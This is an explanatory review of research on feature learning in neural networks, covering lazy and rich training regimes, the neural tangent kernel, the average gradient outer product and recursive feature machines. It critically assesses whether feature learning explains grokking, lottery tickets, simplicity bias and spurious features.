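# Does feature learning explain grokking, lottery tickets, simplicity bias and spurious features?

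## What is feature learning, and what is it asked to explain?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training uses labelled examples to tune the weights until the network's outputs match the labels. The network computes intermediate quantities between its input and output. In a network that sorts photographs, for example, one quantity might respond to a vertical edge and another to a patch of fur. A feature is an intermediate quantity that the network uses to make its prediction. Feature learning occurs when training changes the features themselves, not only how much each one contributes to the prediction.

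A network can fit its training data without any such change, which raises the question of what feature learning contributes. Since 2022, several groups of researchers have argued that it explains four behaviours that had looked like separate puzzles: test accuracy that rises long after the network has fitted its training data (grokking), small subnetworks that train as well as the whole network (lottery tickets), a preference for simple functions (simplicity bias), and reliance on misleading cues (spurious features).

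### Fixed features and moving ones

The smallest network in which the distinction arises has two layers. For an input vector x it computes

f(x) = a₁ max(0, b₁·x) + a₂ max(0, b₂·x) + … + aₘ max(0, bₘ·x).

Each of the m hidden units takes the inner product of x with its own direction bⱼ and outputs zero if the result is negative. These m outputs are the features, and the numbers aⱼ are their weights.

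If the b's stay at their random initial values and training adjusts only the a's, the model is a linear regression on m random features. If the correct label depends on three particular directions in a hundred-dimensional space, probably none of the b's points close to any of them, and the network has to approximate the label by combining poorly aligned units. If training also adjusts the b's, the units can turn towards those three directions.

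Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, tested this with a "teacher" network of three hidden units that produced the labels and a larger "student" trained to reproduce them. When the student started from small random weights, its units moved until they lined up with the teacher's. When it started from large ones, it still fitted the training data almost perfectly, but its weights hardly moved. The b's were free to move in these runs too, but small changes were enough to fit the data. In a 100-dimensional version with 1,000 examples, test error grew with the size of the starting weights.

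### Kernels, and the lazy and rich regimes

A kernel machine is a model that predicts from weighted similarities to training examples:

f(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + c₂K(x, x₂) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ),

with a similarity function K that is normally fixed in advance. Linear regression on fixed features amounts to the same thing, because one can take K(x, x′) to be the sum, over all features, of the feature's value at x times its value at x′.

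When all the weights are free, the similarity that matters comes from gradients. Write w for the full list of parameters and w₀ for their starting values. As long as w stays close to w₀,

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀),

where ∇f lists how the output responds to a nudge in each parameter. The right-hand side is linear in w, with ∇f(w₀, x) as a fixed vector of features. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the similarity that goes with it, K(x, x′) = ∇f(w, x)·∇f(w, x′), and it measures how much a training step on x′ shifts the prediction at x. In the lazy regime the NTK barely changes during training, so the network behaves like a kernel machine with fixed features. In the rich regime the NTK and the internal features change substantially.

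Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, work out a case small enough to do by hand: one hidden unit without the cut-off at zero, f(x) = a(w·x), where w is now just the first-layer weights. If both layers have the same learning rate, the NTK is

K(x, x′) = a²(x·x′) + (w·x)(w·x′).

The first term weights every input direction equally. The second makes two inputs similar when both lie along w. If a starts out much larger than w, the first term dominates and the kernel roughly keeps its initial form. If both start small and equal in size, w has to grow as it turns towards the direction that determines the labels, and the kernel becomes more sensitive to that direction. Kunin and colleagues measure this change with the kernel distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity between the NTK at the start of training and the NTK later on. Values near 0 mean lazy training and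 values well above 0 mean rich training, with a continuum between them.

What decides where a network lands? For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues show that training is lazy when the following ratio is small:

(distance from the initial output to the labels) × (curvature) ÷ (slope)².

Slope and curvature are the sizes of the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the initial output is set to zero and the network's output is multiplied by a factor α, the curvature grows by α and the squared slope by α², so the ratio of curvature to squared slope falls as 1/α. A network with a large output scale needs to move its weights only slightly to reach the labels, and the gradients barely change over such a small distance. Larger initial weights have the same effect, provided the initial output stays bounded. In a network of q layers built like the one above,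 multiplying all the initial weights by λ is equivalent to multiplying the output scale by λ^q.

As the number of hidden units n grows, training becomes lazy if the summed output is divided by √n, but not if it is divided by n. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, puts the options for wide networks on a single scale, given by an exponent r between 0 and ½. One training step changes the hidden representation, which has size √n, by an amount of order nʳ. At a width of 10,000, r = 0 means a relative change of about one per cent per step, which shrinks further as the network widens. At r = ½, the relative change does not depend on width. Only networks with r = ½ still learn features at infinite width, and they need small outputs at the start of training.

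Even so, small initial weights do not guarantee a rich regime. In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) solve the training dynamics of two-layer linear networks exactly and find that the regime depends on the relative size of the two layers' initial weights as well as their overall size.

### Four puzzles

The name grokking comes from *Grokking*, by Power, Burda and colleagues (2022). They trained a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to fill in the table of division modulo 97. The network saw half the entries, with each number shown as an abstract symbol. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the unseen half barely rose until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. For this run they switched off weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the parameters a little at every step, to show how late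 generalisation can begin. Most of their other experiments used weight decay, which more than halved the data the network needed compared with most other changes they tried. The delay also depends on the amount of data. On a table of products of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30 per cent of the entries available, removing one per cent of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With plenty of data, accuracy on the training entries and on the unseen entries rose more or less together.

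Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis in 2019. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) summarises it as the claim that every dense, randomly initialised network contains a smaller subnetwork that can match the whole network's accuracy when trained alone for at most as many steps.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to use simpler functions or features when more complex ones fit the data as well. For example, a threshold on one coordinate and a zigzag boundary in another might both separate two classes of points perfectly. The training loss doesn't favour the threshold, so if a network learns it, something in the architecture or training must explain why. Dominé and colleagues list two such tendencies among the characteristics of the rich regime, one towards weight matrices of low rank,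 which respond to few directions, and one towards sparse solutions, in which most weights are close to zero.

A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. If nearly every photograph of a cow in a collection shows a green field, a classifier can score well by detecting grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach. The cow's shape is the core feature, which stays predictive when the background changes. Nothing in the collection marks grass as the wrong cue. More generally, *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) notes that identifying the features causally related to a label requires information from outside the dataset. A theory of feature learning might therefore predict which of two informative cues a network will adopt, but whether that cue is spurious depends on facts about the world, such as how cows relate to fields.

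### What a causal explanation has to survive

If feature learning causes one of these behaviours, then changing the feature learning and leaving everything else alone should change the behaviour. One way to test whether feature learning is necessary is to freeze the features and see whether the behaviour goes away. Grokking in general does not require feature learning, since *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression and *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that it occurs in regression on fixed features. But the same behaviour can have different causes in different settings, so feature learning may still have caused grokking in Power and colleagues' transformer. The test therefore has to use the same network and task as the claim.

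Freezing a network's features may also make it harder to train, so comparing it with an ordinary network doesn't isolate the effect of feature learning. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Chizat and colleagues compared ordinary image networks with versions pushed into the lazy regime. The ordinary ResNet, a common design, scored 91.0 per cent on test images, and its lazy counterpart scored 56.7. The lazy network reached only 55.0 per cent on its own training images, apparently because the linearised problem was numerically hard to optimise. Other methods with fixed features scored 82.3 and 84.2 per cent on the test, so most of the gap seems to come from that particular way of freezing.

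The reverse check, for sufficiency, is to add feature learning where the behaviour is absent and see whether the behaviour appears. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that Liu and colleagues induced it by greatly increasing the scale of the initial weights. A large initial scale favours lazy training, which fits the view that grokking is feature learning arriving late. But it also gives the network a large weight norm (the overall size of its parameters), and Liu and colleagues attribute grokking to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on that norm. Because changing the initial scale affects both candidate causes, it can't show which one is responsible.

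The hardest test of an explanation is whether it can predict the result before training reveals it. An account of grokking should predict how long the delay in generalization will last. An account of lottery tickets should identify the winning subnetwork, and an account of spurious features should predict which cue the network will adopt.

Observing feature learning alongside a behaviour is not enough to show that it explains the behaviour. Jeffares and van der Schaar illustrate this with a parody. They count the prime numbers among a network's rounded parameters and show that the count tracks test performance through both grokking and double descent (the pattern in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a network gets larger). This correlation gives no reason to believe that primes are responsible for either behaviour.

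Feature learning is a far more plausible cause than prime numbers, but the evidence for it can have the same form. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure of richness that doesn't use accuracy. It compares the activity just before a network's last layer with the output, and runs from 0 (richest, with no more active dimensions than the output needs) to 1. In a transformer learning arithmetic modulo 97, the measure fell from 0.51 before grokking to 0.11 after, while test accuracy rose from 5.2 to 99.8 per cent. This fits the feature-learning account, but features can also change thoroughly and be useless for the real task. When an image network was trained on CIFAR-10 with all the labels shuffled, the measure was 0.034, almost the same as the 0.031 it reached with the true labels, but test accuracy was 9.5 per cent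 instead of 95.0.

Changed features can even be worse than the original ones. Nam and colleagues encoded the correct label in the first ten pixels of handwritten digit images during training, and random labels in the same pixels at test time. The fully trained network relied on those pixels and did badly. A network with only its last layer trained used the whole image and did better.

These results also bear on the risk that "feature learning" becomes a new name for the thing it is meant to explain. If the term covers any change in the representation, then "the network generalised because it learned features" may mean only "the network generalised because something inside it changed". Kunin and colleagues remark that researchers do commonly define the rich regime simply as whatever is not lazy. Nam and colleagues trained a network with heavy weight decay and a negligible learning rate, so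 that its weights shrank and its accuracy stayed at chance, about 10 per cent. The similarity between its initial and final kernels still fell from 1.0 to 0.20, so a definition based on kernel change would count the network as having learned features.

*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) makes the related argument that the lazy-rich split is too coarse, and proposes tracking task-relevant changes in the representation's geometry. Whatever the measure, a substantive explanation must specify which features change, in what direction and when. One candidate measure is the average gradient outer product (AGOP), which records the input directions that change the prediction most.

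### Are the puzzles worth explaining?

Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that grokking, lottery tickets and double descent deserve explanations of their own, and argue that all three are edge cases with little bearing on practice. Grokking mostly appears on small algorithmic datasets and weakens as the data grow, which agrees with what Power and colleagues saw. They accept that lottery tickets exist broadly, but the original way of finding one begins by training the full network, which defeats the purpose of saving compute by starting with a smaller one. They quote Frankle himself saying in 2023 that people should no longer work on lottery tickets as a research area.

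Researchers disagree about whether grokking is rare. Jeffares and van der Schaar write that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings have so far failed, but Xu and colleagues cite several reports of it in large language models.

They still think odd phenomena are worth studying, because these are extreme cases that take few resources to study and can show where a broad theory fails. They distinguish such theories, which explain how deep learning works in general, from narrow ad hoc hypotheses made to fit one phenomenon after the fact. They count research on the transition from lazy training to feature learning among the useful work that grokking has prompted. An account of grokking could be correct without helping anyone build a better model. But they also ask that a theory predict something outside the setting in which it was developed, and that requirement applies whether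 or not a theory has to be useful. An account of feature learning built on modular arithmetic could be tested on simplicity bias and spurious features, neither of which they discuss.

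## How can learned features be measured with gradients?

The kernel distance shows that a network's representation has changed, but not which parts of the input the network has learned to rely on. Two matrices show this for each layer, one computed from the layer's weights and the other from the gradients of the network's output. Much of the case for feature learning as a general explanation depends on how closely the two matrices agree.

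### Two matrices

The neural feature matrix (NFM) of a layer with weights W is WᵀW. If the layer's input changes by a vector v, its raw output changes by Wv, and the squared length of that change is vᵀ(WᵀW)v. The NFM therefore shows how strongly the layer amplifies each input direction. Its diagonal shows this for each input coordinate, so if the first layer takes in images, the diagonal can be drawn as a map of pixels.

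Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, trained two networks to detect glasses in photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They froze the first layer of one network at its random starting values and trained every layer of the other. Both networks fitted the training data equally well, but the fully trained one made fewer errors on new photographs, and the diagonal of its first-layer NFM came to show a glasses-shaped pattern.

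The average gradient outer product (AGOP) starts from the predictor f instead of the weights:

AGOP = (1/n) [∇f(x₁)∇f(x₁)ᵀ + … + ∇f(xₙ)∇f(xₙ)ᵀ].

Here ∇f is the gradient with respect to the input. (The neural tangent kernel uses gradients with respect to the parameters.) For a unit vector v, the number vᵀ(AGOP)v is the average squared rate at which the prediction changes along v. Computing the AGOP requires only the data and a differentiable f, so it can be done for a kernel machine as well as a neural network.

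The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 0.1x₂ has gradient (2, 0.1) at a data point with x₁ = 1 and (−2, 0.1) at one with x₁ = −1. Both outer products have 4 and 0.01 on the diagonal. Their off-diagonal entries are 0.2 and −0.2, which average to zero, so the AGOP is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.01. Averaging the gradients themselves would give (0, 0.1), in which the dependence on x₁ has cancelled out.

A kernel can use such a matrix to measure distance. Radhakrishnan and colleagues take

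K_M(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖_M), where ‖x − z‖_M² = (x − z)ᵀM(x − z).

With M equal to the identity matrix and γ = 1, two points one unit apart have similarity 0.37, whichever coordinate separates them. With the AGOP as M, a unit step along x₁ has length 2 and a unit step along x₂ has length 0.1, so the similarities become 0.14 and 0.90. Points that differ only in x₂ are now near duplicates under the kernel, which is roughly right for this f, and the kernel machine needs fewer examples to cover the space.

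In the same example, the AGOP identifies the relevant axis, but the regression still has to learn that the function depends on the square of that coordinate. The function has equal values at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), yet the distance between those points has grown from 2 to 4.

### How well they match

The neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a solution) is the claim that in a trained network the two matrices are proportional at every layer:

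WᵀW ∝ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(hᵢ)∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ,

where hᵢ is the layer's input for example i, and f is the part of the network from that layer onwards. Later versions raise the right-hand side to some power.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues draw three conclusions that need separate evidence. The first is that the AGOP describes the features a network has learned. The second is that networks learn features by up-weighting the most influential inputs, which makes the AGOP the mechanism of feature learning. The third is that the AGOP is enough to learn features in a model that isn't a network.

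To test the descriptive claim, they trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units on 121 classification tasks with tabular data. The median correlation between the NFM and the AGOP was above 0.85, and consistently higher than the correlation between the NFMs before and after training. On four CelebA tasks, the first-layer correlation was between 0.970 and 0.998. The match was closer in networks with limited width or small initial weights, both of which favour rich training.

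The tabular experiments started the first layer near zero and subtracted each layer's starting weights before computing the trained NFM. The 0.85 figure therefore applies to the change in the weights, while the ansatz as written is about the weights themselves. The change is arguably the better thing to measure for a theory of feature learning, but measuring it gives less direct evidence for the ansatz itself.

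Similarity can also be high before training. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) compared the NFM with the fifth root of the AGOP in a network with five linear layers, using cosine similarity. This measure treats each matrix as a long list of numbers and equals 1 when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other. The similarity was 1.000 after training, but it was already 0.915 before training, presumably because taking a root makes the eigenvalues more equal, so any such matrix becomes more like the identity.

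A chain of L single linear units, each with weight w, shows where the fifth root comes from. The chain computes f(x) = wᴸx, so the NFM of the first layer is w² and the AGOP is w²ᴸ. The NFM is therefore the AGOP to the power 1/L, which is the fifth root when L = 5. Tansley and colleagues prove the matrix version for deep linear networks under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. Their proof requires neighbouring layers to start "balanced", meaning that WₗWₗᵀ equals Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁. If the layers start unbalanced, weight decay of strength λ shrinks the imbalance in proportion to e^(−2λt), and the relation holds in the limit of long training.

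Raising a matrix to a power changes its eigenvalues but not its eigenvectors, so an ansatz with the wrong exponent still has the right directions but the wrong relative strengths. However, choosing the exponent after seeing the network makes the ansatz easier to satisfy.

With nonlinear units, the NFM may not be proportional to any power of the AGOP. Tansley and colleagues consider f(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) on data spread evenly over a square centered at the origin. Two hidden units, one for each coordinate, compute this function exactly, and their NFM is the identity. Each coordinate is positive half the time and both are positive a quarter of the time, so the AGOP has ½ on the diagonal and ¼ off it. No power of that matrix is proportional to the identity. The two matrices still have a cosine similarity of 0.89, so the example shows that the proportionality can fail to be exact, but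 not that the correlation is poor.

They fix the mismatch by adding a third hidden unit that points along (1, 1) and has an output weight of zero. The NFM now has 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it, which makes it exactly proportional to the AGOP, but the network still computes the same function. The AGOP depends only on the function and the data, while the NFM also depends on how the network's weights represent the function, so any link between them has to come from training.

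*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) includes a case in which even the correlation almost disappears. The target is y = 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and the network's hidden units square their inputs. Almost every input is the point (1, 1, 0, 0), but with a probability of one in 100,000 it is a random point whose coordinates are 0, 1 or 2. At the common point the gradient is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so the AGOP is concentrated on x₁ and x₂. But the coefficient of x₃x₄ is fifty times larger than that of x₁x₂, so a network trained with weight decay has most of its weight on x₃ and x₄. After training, the cosine similarity between the NFM and the AGOP was below 0.068. Boix-Adsera and colleagues prove that suitable choices of the data and weight decay can make this similarity arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the exponent.

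They designed this dataset to break the ansatz, and few real datasets are as lopsided. But it shows that the AGOP measures influence averaged over the data, so an input that matters a great deal, but only rarely, can have little effect on it.

In place of the ansatz they offer an equation that must hold when training with weight decay has converged. If ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and λ is the strength of the weight decay, then

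WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ (∇ₕℓᵢ)hᵢᵀ.

The proof starts at convergence, where the gradient of the total loss with respect to W is zero. This means λW equals minus the average of (loss gradient at the layer's output) × (layer's input)ᵀ. Multiplying on the left by Wᵀ turns the gradient at the layer's output into the gradient at its input, and dividing by λ gives the result. Boix-Adsera and colleagues call the right-hand side FACT, after the theorem.

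FACT has no exponent to tune. Its similarity to the NFM was 0.994 on the dataset where the AGOP failed, and at convergence it generally matched the NFM better than the AGOP did in five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. However, FACT needs weight decay, and its correlation with the NFM is low for most of training and rises sharply only near the end, which is a serious drawback for tracking when features change. The AGOP remains a useful approximate description of learned features in ordinary networks, but the exact law that Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed doesn't hold in general.

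### Where the match comes from

Supporting the causal claim requires explaining how training produces the match. In the simplest case Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove, there is one training example x, and only the first layer W is trained, starting from zero. Each gradient step adds a matrix uxᵀ for some vector u, so W always has that form, and WᵀW is a multiple of xxᵀ. The gradient of f is Wᵀ times another vector, so it is a multiple of x, and its outer product is also a multiple of xxᵀ. This holds for any number of steps and any network depth.

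With many training examples, the proofs require stricter conditions. One proof covers a single gradient step starting from zero. Two others cover two-layer linear networks, one with a fixed random outer layer and the other with both layers trained for only two steps.

Their most general theorem covers ReLU networks of any depth. It assumes Gaussian inputs and random, infinitely wide later layers, and it uses a standard simplification that replaces weight matrices with fresh random copies when computing gradients. Under these conditions, the AGOP averaged over the random output weights is proportional to the first layer's NFM. The theorem holds for any first-layer weights, including untrained ones. It therefore shows that gradients take on the structure of the weights they pass through, but it can't show that training on those gradients produced the structure.

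Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, explain why. By the chain rule, the gradient at a layer's input is Wᵀ times the gradient at its raw output. Write H for the average outer product of the gradients at the raw output. Then

NFM = WᵀW and AGOP = WᵀHW.

If H is the identity, the two are trivially equal. Otherwise, the shared W still produces some of the correlation, and the rest depends on whether H and W are aligned.

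Beaglehole and colleagues measured the two parts on a task whose label is x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁ and whose other inputs are irrelevant. In the trained network, H was far from the identity, and the NFM and AGOP had a correlation of 0.93. When they replaced H with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, the correlation fell to 0.53. A correlation of about 0.5 can therefore occur without alignment, which matters when interpreting the other figures.

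Gradient descent supplies the alignment. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the output at the layer's raw output for example i. A training step on that example changes W by a multiple of gᵢhᵢᵀ, while H is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ. The updates to W therefore consist of the same vectors that make up H. After a short time, the change ΔW in the weights satisfies

ΔWᵀΔW ∝ XᵀRSRX and ΔWᵀHΔW ∝ XᵀRS²RX.

The rows of X are the layer's inputs, R is a diagonal matrix of error terms, and S is the matrix of inner products gᵢ·gⱼ. The two expressions are identical except that one contains S where the other contains S², and S and S² have the same eigenvectors. Beaglehole and colleagues prove that the correlation between the expressions tends to 1 for a very wide network with one hidden layer, provided that the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and that the target and the amount of data meet certain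 conditions.

This account predicts how far the early correlation should fall on each of a family of datasets designed to make S and S² differ sharply, and the measured values were close to the predictions. It also explains why the match fails to develop when the initial weights W are large. The change ΔW is then small relative to W, so the NFM stays close to the identity.

On this view, gradient descent builds the weights from the same gradients that enter the AGOP, so the weights come to resemble the AGOP even though gradient descent never computes it. The resemblance can appear within the first few steps, before the network has learned much, so a high correlation for the change in the weights is weak evidence that the features are good. It is fair to say that the network up-weights influential inputs, but this is a result of gradient descent, not a separate process that an experimenter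 could switch off.

Speed Limited Optimization, a training rule from Beaglehole and colleagues, comes closest to an intervention. It rescales each layer's gradient so that the layer moves at a fixed speed, set high for the first layer and low for the others. With this rule, the correlation came close to 1 at every initial scale, and the first-layer features moved closer to those of the true target. But the rule works by forcing the first-layer weights to move, so these results are evidence about weight movement, not about the AGOP in particular.

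A rival account leaves out the gradients of a fitted predictor altogether. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, study networks trained one layer at a time from very small weights. Early in training, apart from a drift towards the direction most correlated with the label, each unit's weights grow according to the matrix

C = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢhᵢhᵢᵀ.

Suppose the label is x₁x₂ and the inputs are independent standard normal variables. With plenty of data, C is close to a matrix with 1 in entries (1,2) and (2,1) and 0 elsewhere, whose leading eigenvectors span the plane of x₁ and x₂. Dandi and colleagues turned this into an algorithm that, at each layer, keeps the leading eigenvectors and then applies a random nonlinear map. In classifying CIFAR-10 images as animals or vehicles, it could match the early performance of layer-by-layer gradient descent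 and did better when data and training time were short. The theory describes a simplified limit, and ordinary training may differ. But it gives an example of feature learning in which labels and inputs determine the directions before the network has a good predictor to take gradients of.

### Learning features without a network

The strongest evidence for the AGOP concerns sufficiency. Radhakrishnan and colleagues put the AGOP into a kernel machine and called the result a recursive feature machine (RFM), which works as follows.

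1. Set M to the identity matrix.
2. Fit kernel regression with the kernel K_M. This means solving a system of linear equations for the coefficients of the training examples.
3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted f on the training inputs.
4. Replace M with the AGOP and return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

Many later versions use a power of the AGOP in step 4, most often the square root (*Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, 2026). In the example with entries 4 and 0.01, the square root would stretch a unit step along x₁ to 1.41 and shrink one along x₂ to 0.32, both smaller changes than with the AGOP itself.

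In a network, every training step changes the features and the predictor together. An RFM fits the predictor in step 2 with the features fixed, then updates the features by an explicit formula in steps 3 and 4. It has no layers of weights to train by gradient descent, so there is no initial weight scale to confound the result. Stopping after the first fit gives an ordinary kernel machine. This is a much cleaner control than a frozen network such as the lazy ResNet, because kernel regression with fixed features has an exact solution.

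On the 121 tabular datasets, the RFM had an average accuracy of 85.37 per cent, compared with 83.76 for the same kernel without feature learning and 79.37 for neural networks. Feature learning thus added 1.6 points on average, and generally more on the larger datasets. Training the RFM took 40 minutes, compared with 5 hours for the networks. *xRFM* (2025) develops the algorithm into a practical tool for tabular data and likens it to a supervised form of principal component analysis.

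RFMs and networks also find similar features. On 12 CelebA tasks, the leading eigenvector of the RFM's matrix M had a correlation above 0.99 with that of the network's first-layer NFM. However, the target function has its own gradient outer product, which doesn't depend on any model, and Beaglehole and colleagues point out that the AGOP of a network that has learned enough about the target will approximate this matrix. Two models that both solve the task should therefore agree on the main direction even if they learned it in different ways, so the correlation is limited evidence that RFMs and networks learn features by the same process.

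FACT also works in place of the AGOP. Boix-Adsera and colleagues compared the two matrices in otherwise similar algorithms. Averaged over 120 tabular datasets, the FACT version scored 85.22 per cent, the AGOP version 85.10 and the kernel without feature learning 83.71. Both versions also solved sparse parity problems, in which the label depends on the sign of a product of two to four coordinates out of fifty, and both identified the relevant coordinates. For kernels that depend only on inner products, both updates are weighted sums over the same pairs of training points, and both sets of weights measure similarity. The two versions also behave alike on modular arithmetic, where *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) had already reported grokking in RFMs.

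Theory supports sufficiency in some settings. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (2024) establishes it for a linear version of the algorithm. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that when a target depends on only a few directions of the input, the AGOP of a single kernel fit can identify those directions, even if the fit has captured only the simpler, low-degree part of the target. One round can therefore improve the features while the predictions are still poor. The amount of data the second fit then needs is only conjectured.

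The feedback loop can also permanently lose coordinates that matter. As *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) explains, a coordinate with zero gradient gets a zero in the AGOP, so the next fit ignores it and later rounds cannot recover it. The central-subspace proof avoids this by adding a small multiple of the identity to M. *K-Inverse-RFM* also proposes a modified algorithm to close a gap between RFMs and neural networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data. *Breaking Data Symmetry* argues that feature-learning kernels generalise only if the training data break certain symmetries.

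A standard RFM also learns only a linear rescaling of the raw input, which corresponds to the first layer of a network. To imitate deeper layers, *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) uses a version called Deep RFM. At each layer, Deep RFM fits a kernel machine, transforms the data with the resulting AGOP and passes them through an untrained random nonlinear map. This map supplies new nonlinear features for the next AGOP to select from, whereas a deep network produces such features with trained weights.

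## What did the experiments behind the single-mechanism claim show?

Besides proposing the ansatz, Radhakrishnan and colleagues argued that the same up-weighting of influential inputs explains all four puzzles. Kernel machines with fixed features were not thought to show these behaviours, so the group looked for each one in fully connected networks and in RFMs. If a kernel machine begins to show a behaviour once the AGOP reshapes its kernel, then the AGOP is sufficient for that behaviour, at least in that model.

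The claim has one strong form and two weaker ones. The paper presents the four behaviours as results of alternating between selecting features and fitting a predictor, but its abstract says only that the ansatz "sheds light on" them. UC San Diego's news article on the paper's publication in *Science*, *How do neural networks learn?*, quotes co-author Mikhail Belkin as saying that the mechanism explains "at least some of how" networks pay selective attention. The experiments support the weaker forms much better than the strong one.

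### Digits beside photographs

To study simplicity bias, Radhakrishnan and colleagues joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a handwritten digit from MNIST. Each class had its own digit, so either half of the image was enough to identify the class. They trained a network with five hidden layers of 64 units on 50,000 of these images, with a fifth of them set aside for validation. After training, the diagonals of the first-layer NFM and the RFM's matrix were both concentrated on the digit. The correlation between the two was 0.943.

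Shah and colleagues had already shown, by altering such images, that networks rely on the digit. Radhakrishnan and colleagues add that a matrix displays this reliance directly and that a kernel machine with the AGOP also relies on the digit. But neither matrix explains why the models rely on the digit rather than the photograph. They say that digits are "presumably" simpler than photographs, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

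A small linear example shows how much the AGOP can contribute. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the two inputs are x₁ = 2y and x₂ = y. Each input determines the label exactly, but x₁ varies over twice the range. Among the linear models w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ that fit the data, the one with the smallest weights has w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.2. The diagonal entries of its AGOP are the squares of these weights, 0.16 and 0.04. Refitting with a linear kernel that uses this diagonal as M gives weights of about 0.47 and 0.06, which raises the ratio of w₁ to w₂ from 2 to 8. Another round raises it to 128, and in general one round turns a ratio of r into 2r².

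If the two inputs had the same range, the ratio would start at 1 and stay there, because up-weighting only amplifies a preference that the first fit already has. For the joined images, the AGOP can therefore explain why the photograph ends up with so little weight, but the initial preference for the digit has to come from the data and the starting model. MNIST digits have high contrast and look much alike within a class, so an ordinary distance between images may already favour them. Testing a kernel machine with fixed features would show how large the initial preference is, but the demonstration compares only two models, both of which learn features.

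### Eyes instead of lips

The experiment on spurious features goes further because it changes the inputs and measures how much performance drops. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained an RFM to detect lipstick in CelebA photographs, its matrix gave high weight to the eyes. They reasoned that if networks learn the same features as RFMs, a network trained on this task should also depend on the eyes. They tested this by pasting one person's eyes into every test photograph, and then did the same with the lips.

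Replacing the eyes reduced the network's accuracy from 90.53 per cent to about 55 per cent, which is close to guessing because the test set contained equal numbers of each class. Replacing the lips reduced accuracy by only 4.87 points, although the lip patch covered 1,260 pixels and the eye patch 477. Similarly, replacing a 17,280-pixel patch around the ears with one from another photograph reduced an earring classifier's accuracy from 76.11 per cent to 71.58 per cent, while replacing a 426-pixel patch around the eyes reduced it to 53.25 per cent.

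Of the four demonstrations, this one comes closest to a prediction made in advance, because the cue was found in one model's matrix and then confirmed by an intervention on a different model. The lip test also makes it unlikely that pasting in just any patch would have done as much harm. Eyes are a plausible cue for lipstick, since people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too. The donor was also a man, so his eyes may have pushed the network towards "no lipstick" on every face.

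The lipstick test doesn't show whether feature learning caused the network to rely on the eyes. For the CelebA tasks, Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran the RFM for only one iteration, so the matrix that highlighted the eyes was the AGOP of an ordinary kernel machine. That model was already sensitive to the eyes before it had learned any features. Feature learning may have made the network depend on the eyes much more, but showing this would require repeating the eye-swapping test on a network with frozen features. The group had trained such a network to detect glasses, but ran the lipstick test only on a fully trained one.

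### Planes, trucks and a star

To produce delayed generalisation, Radhakrishnan and colleagues took 500 photographs of planes and 53 of trucks from STL-10, another standard image collection. They drew a star eight pixels tall and seven wide in the upper left corner of each photograph, bright on the trucks and black on the planes. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 80 per cent of the photographs and kept the rest for validation. The test set had 800 photographs of each class, also marked with the star.

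The network soon fitted nearly all its training data. Its test accuracy then rose from about 80 per cent to 99.38 per cent over the last 120 epochs (passes through the training data), while the star appeared in the first-layer NFM. In an earlier version with a five-by-five square instead of the star, test accuracy rose from 85 per cent to 99.68 per cent. Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe this as behaviour similar to grokking, and the hedge is reasonable because the delay was short. Each training step used the whole training set, so 120 epochs were only 120 steps, whereas the delay lasted about 100,000 steps in the transformer that Power and colleagues trained on modular division.

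The RFM version has a proper control, an ordinary kernel machine that fitted all the training images and scored 55.8 per cent on the test. Three rounds of updates to the diagonal of M raised the test score to 100 per cent, while training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. The kernel and the data were the same before and after, so the rise must come from the change in M. This is good evidence that the AGOP is sufficient to raise test accuracy after the training data have been fitted.

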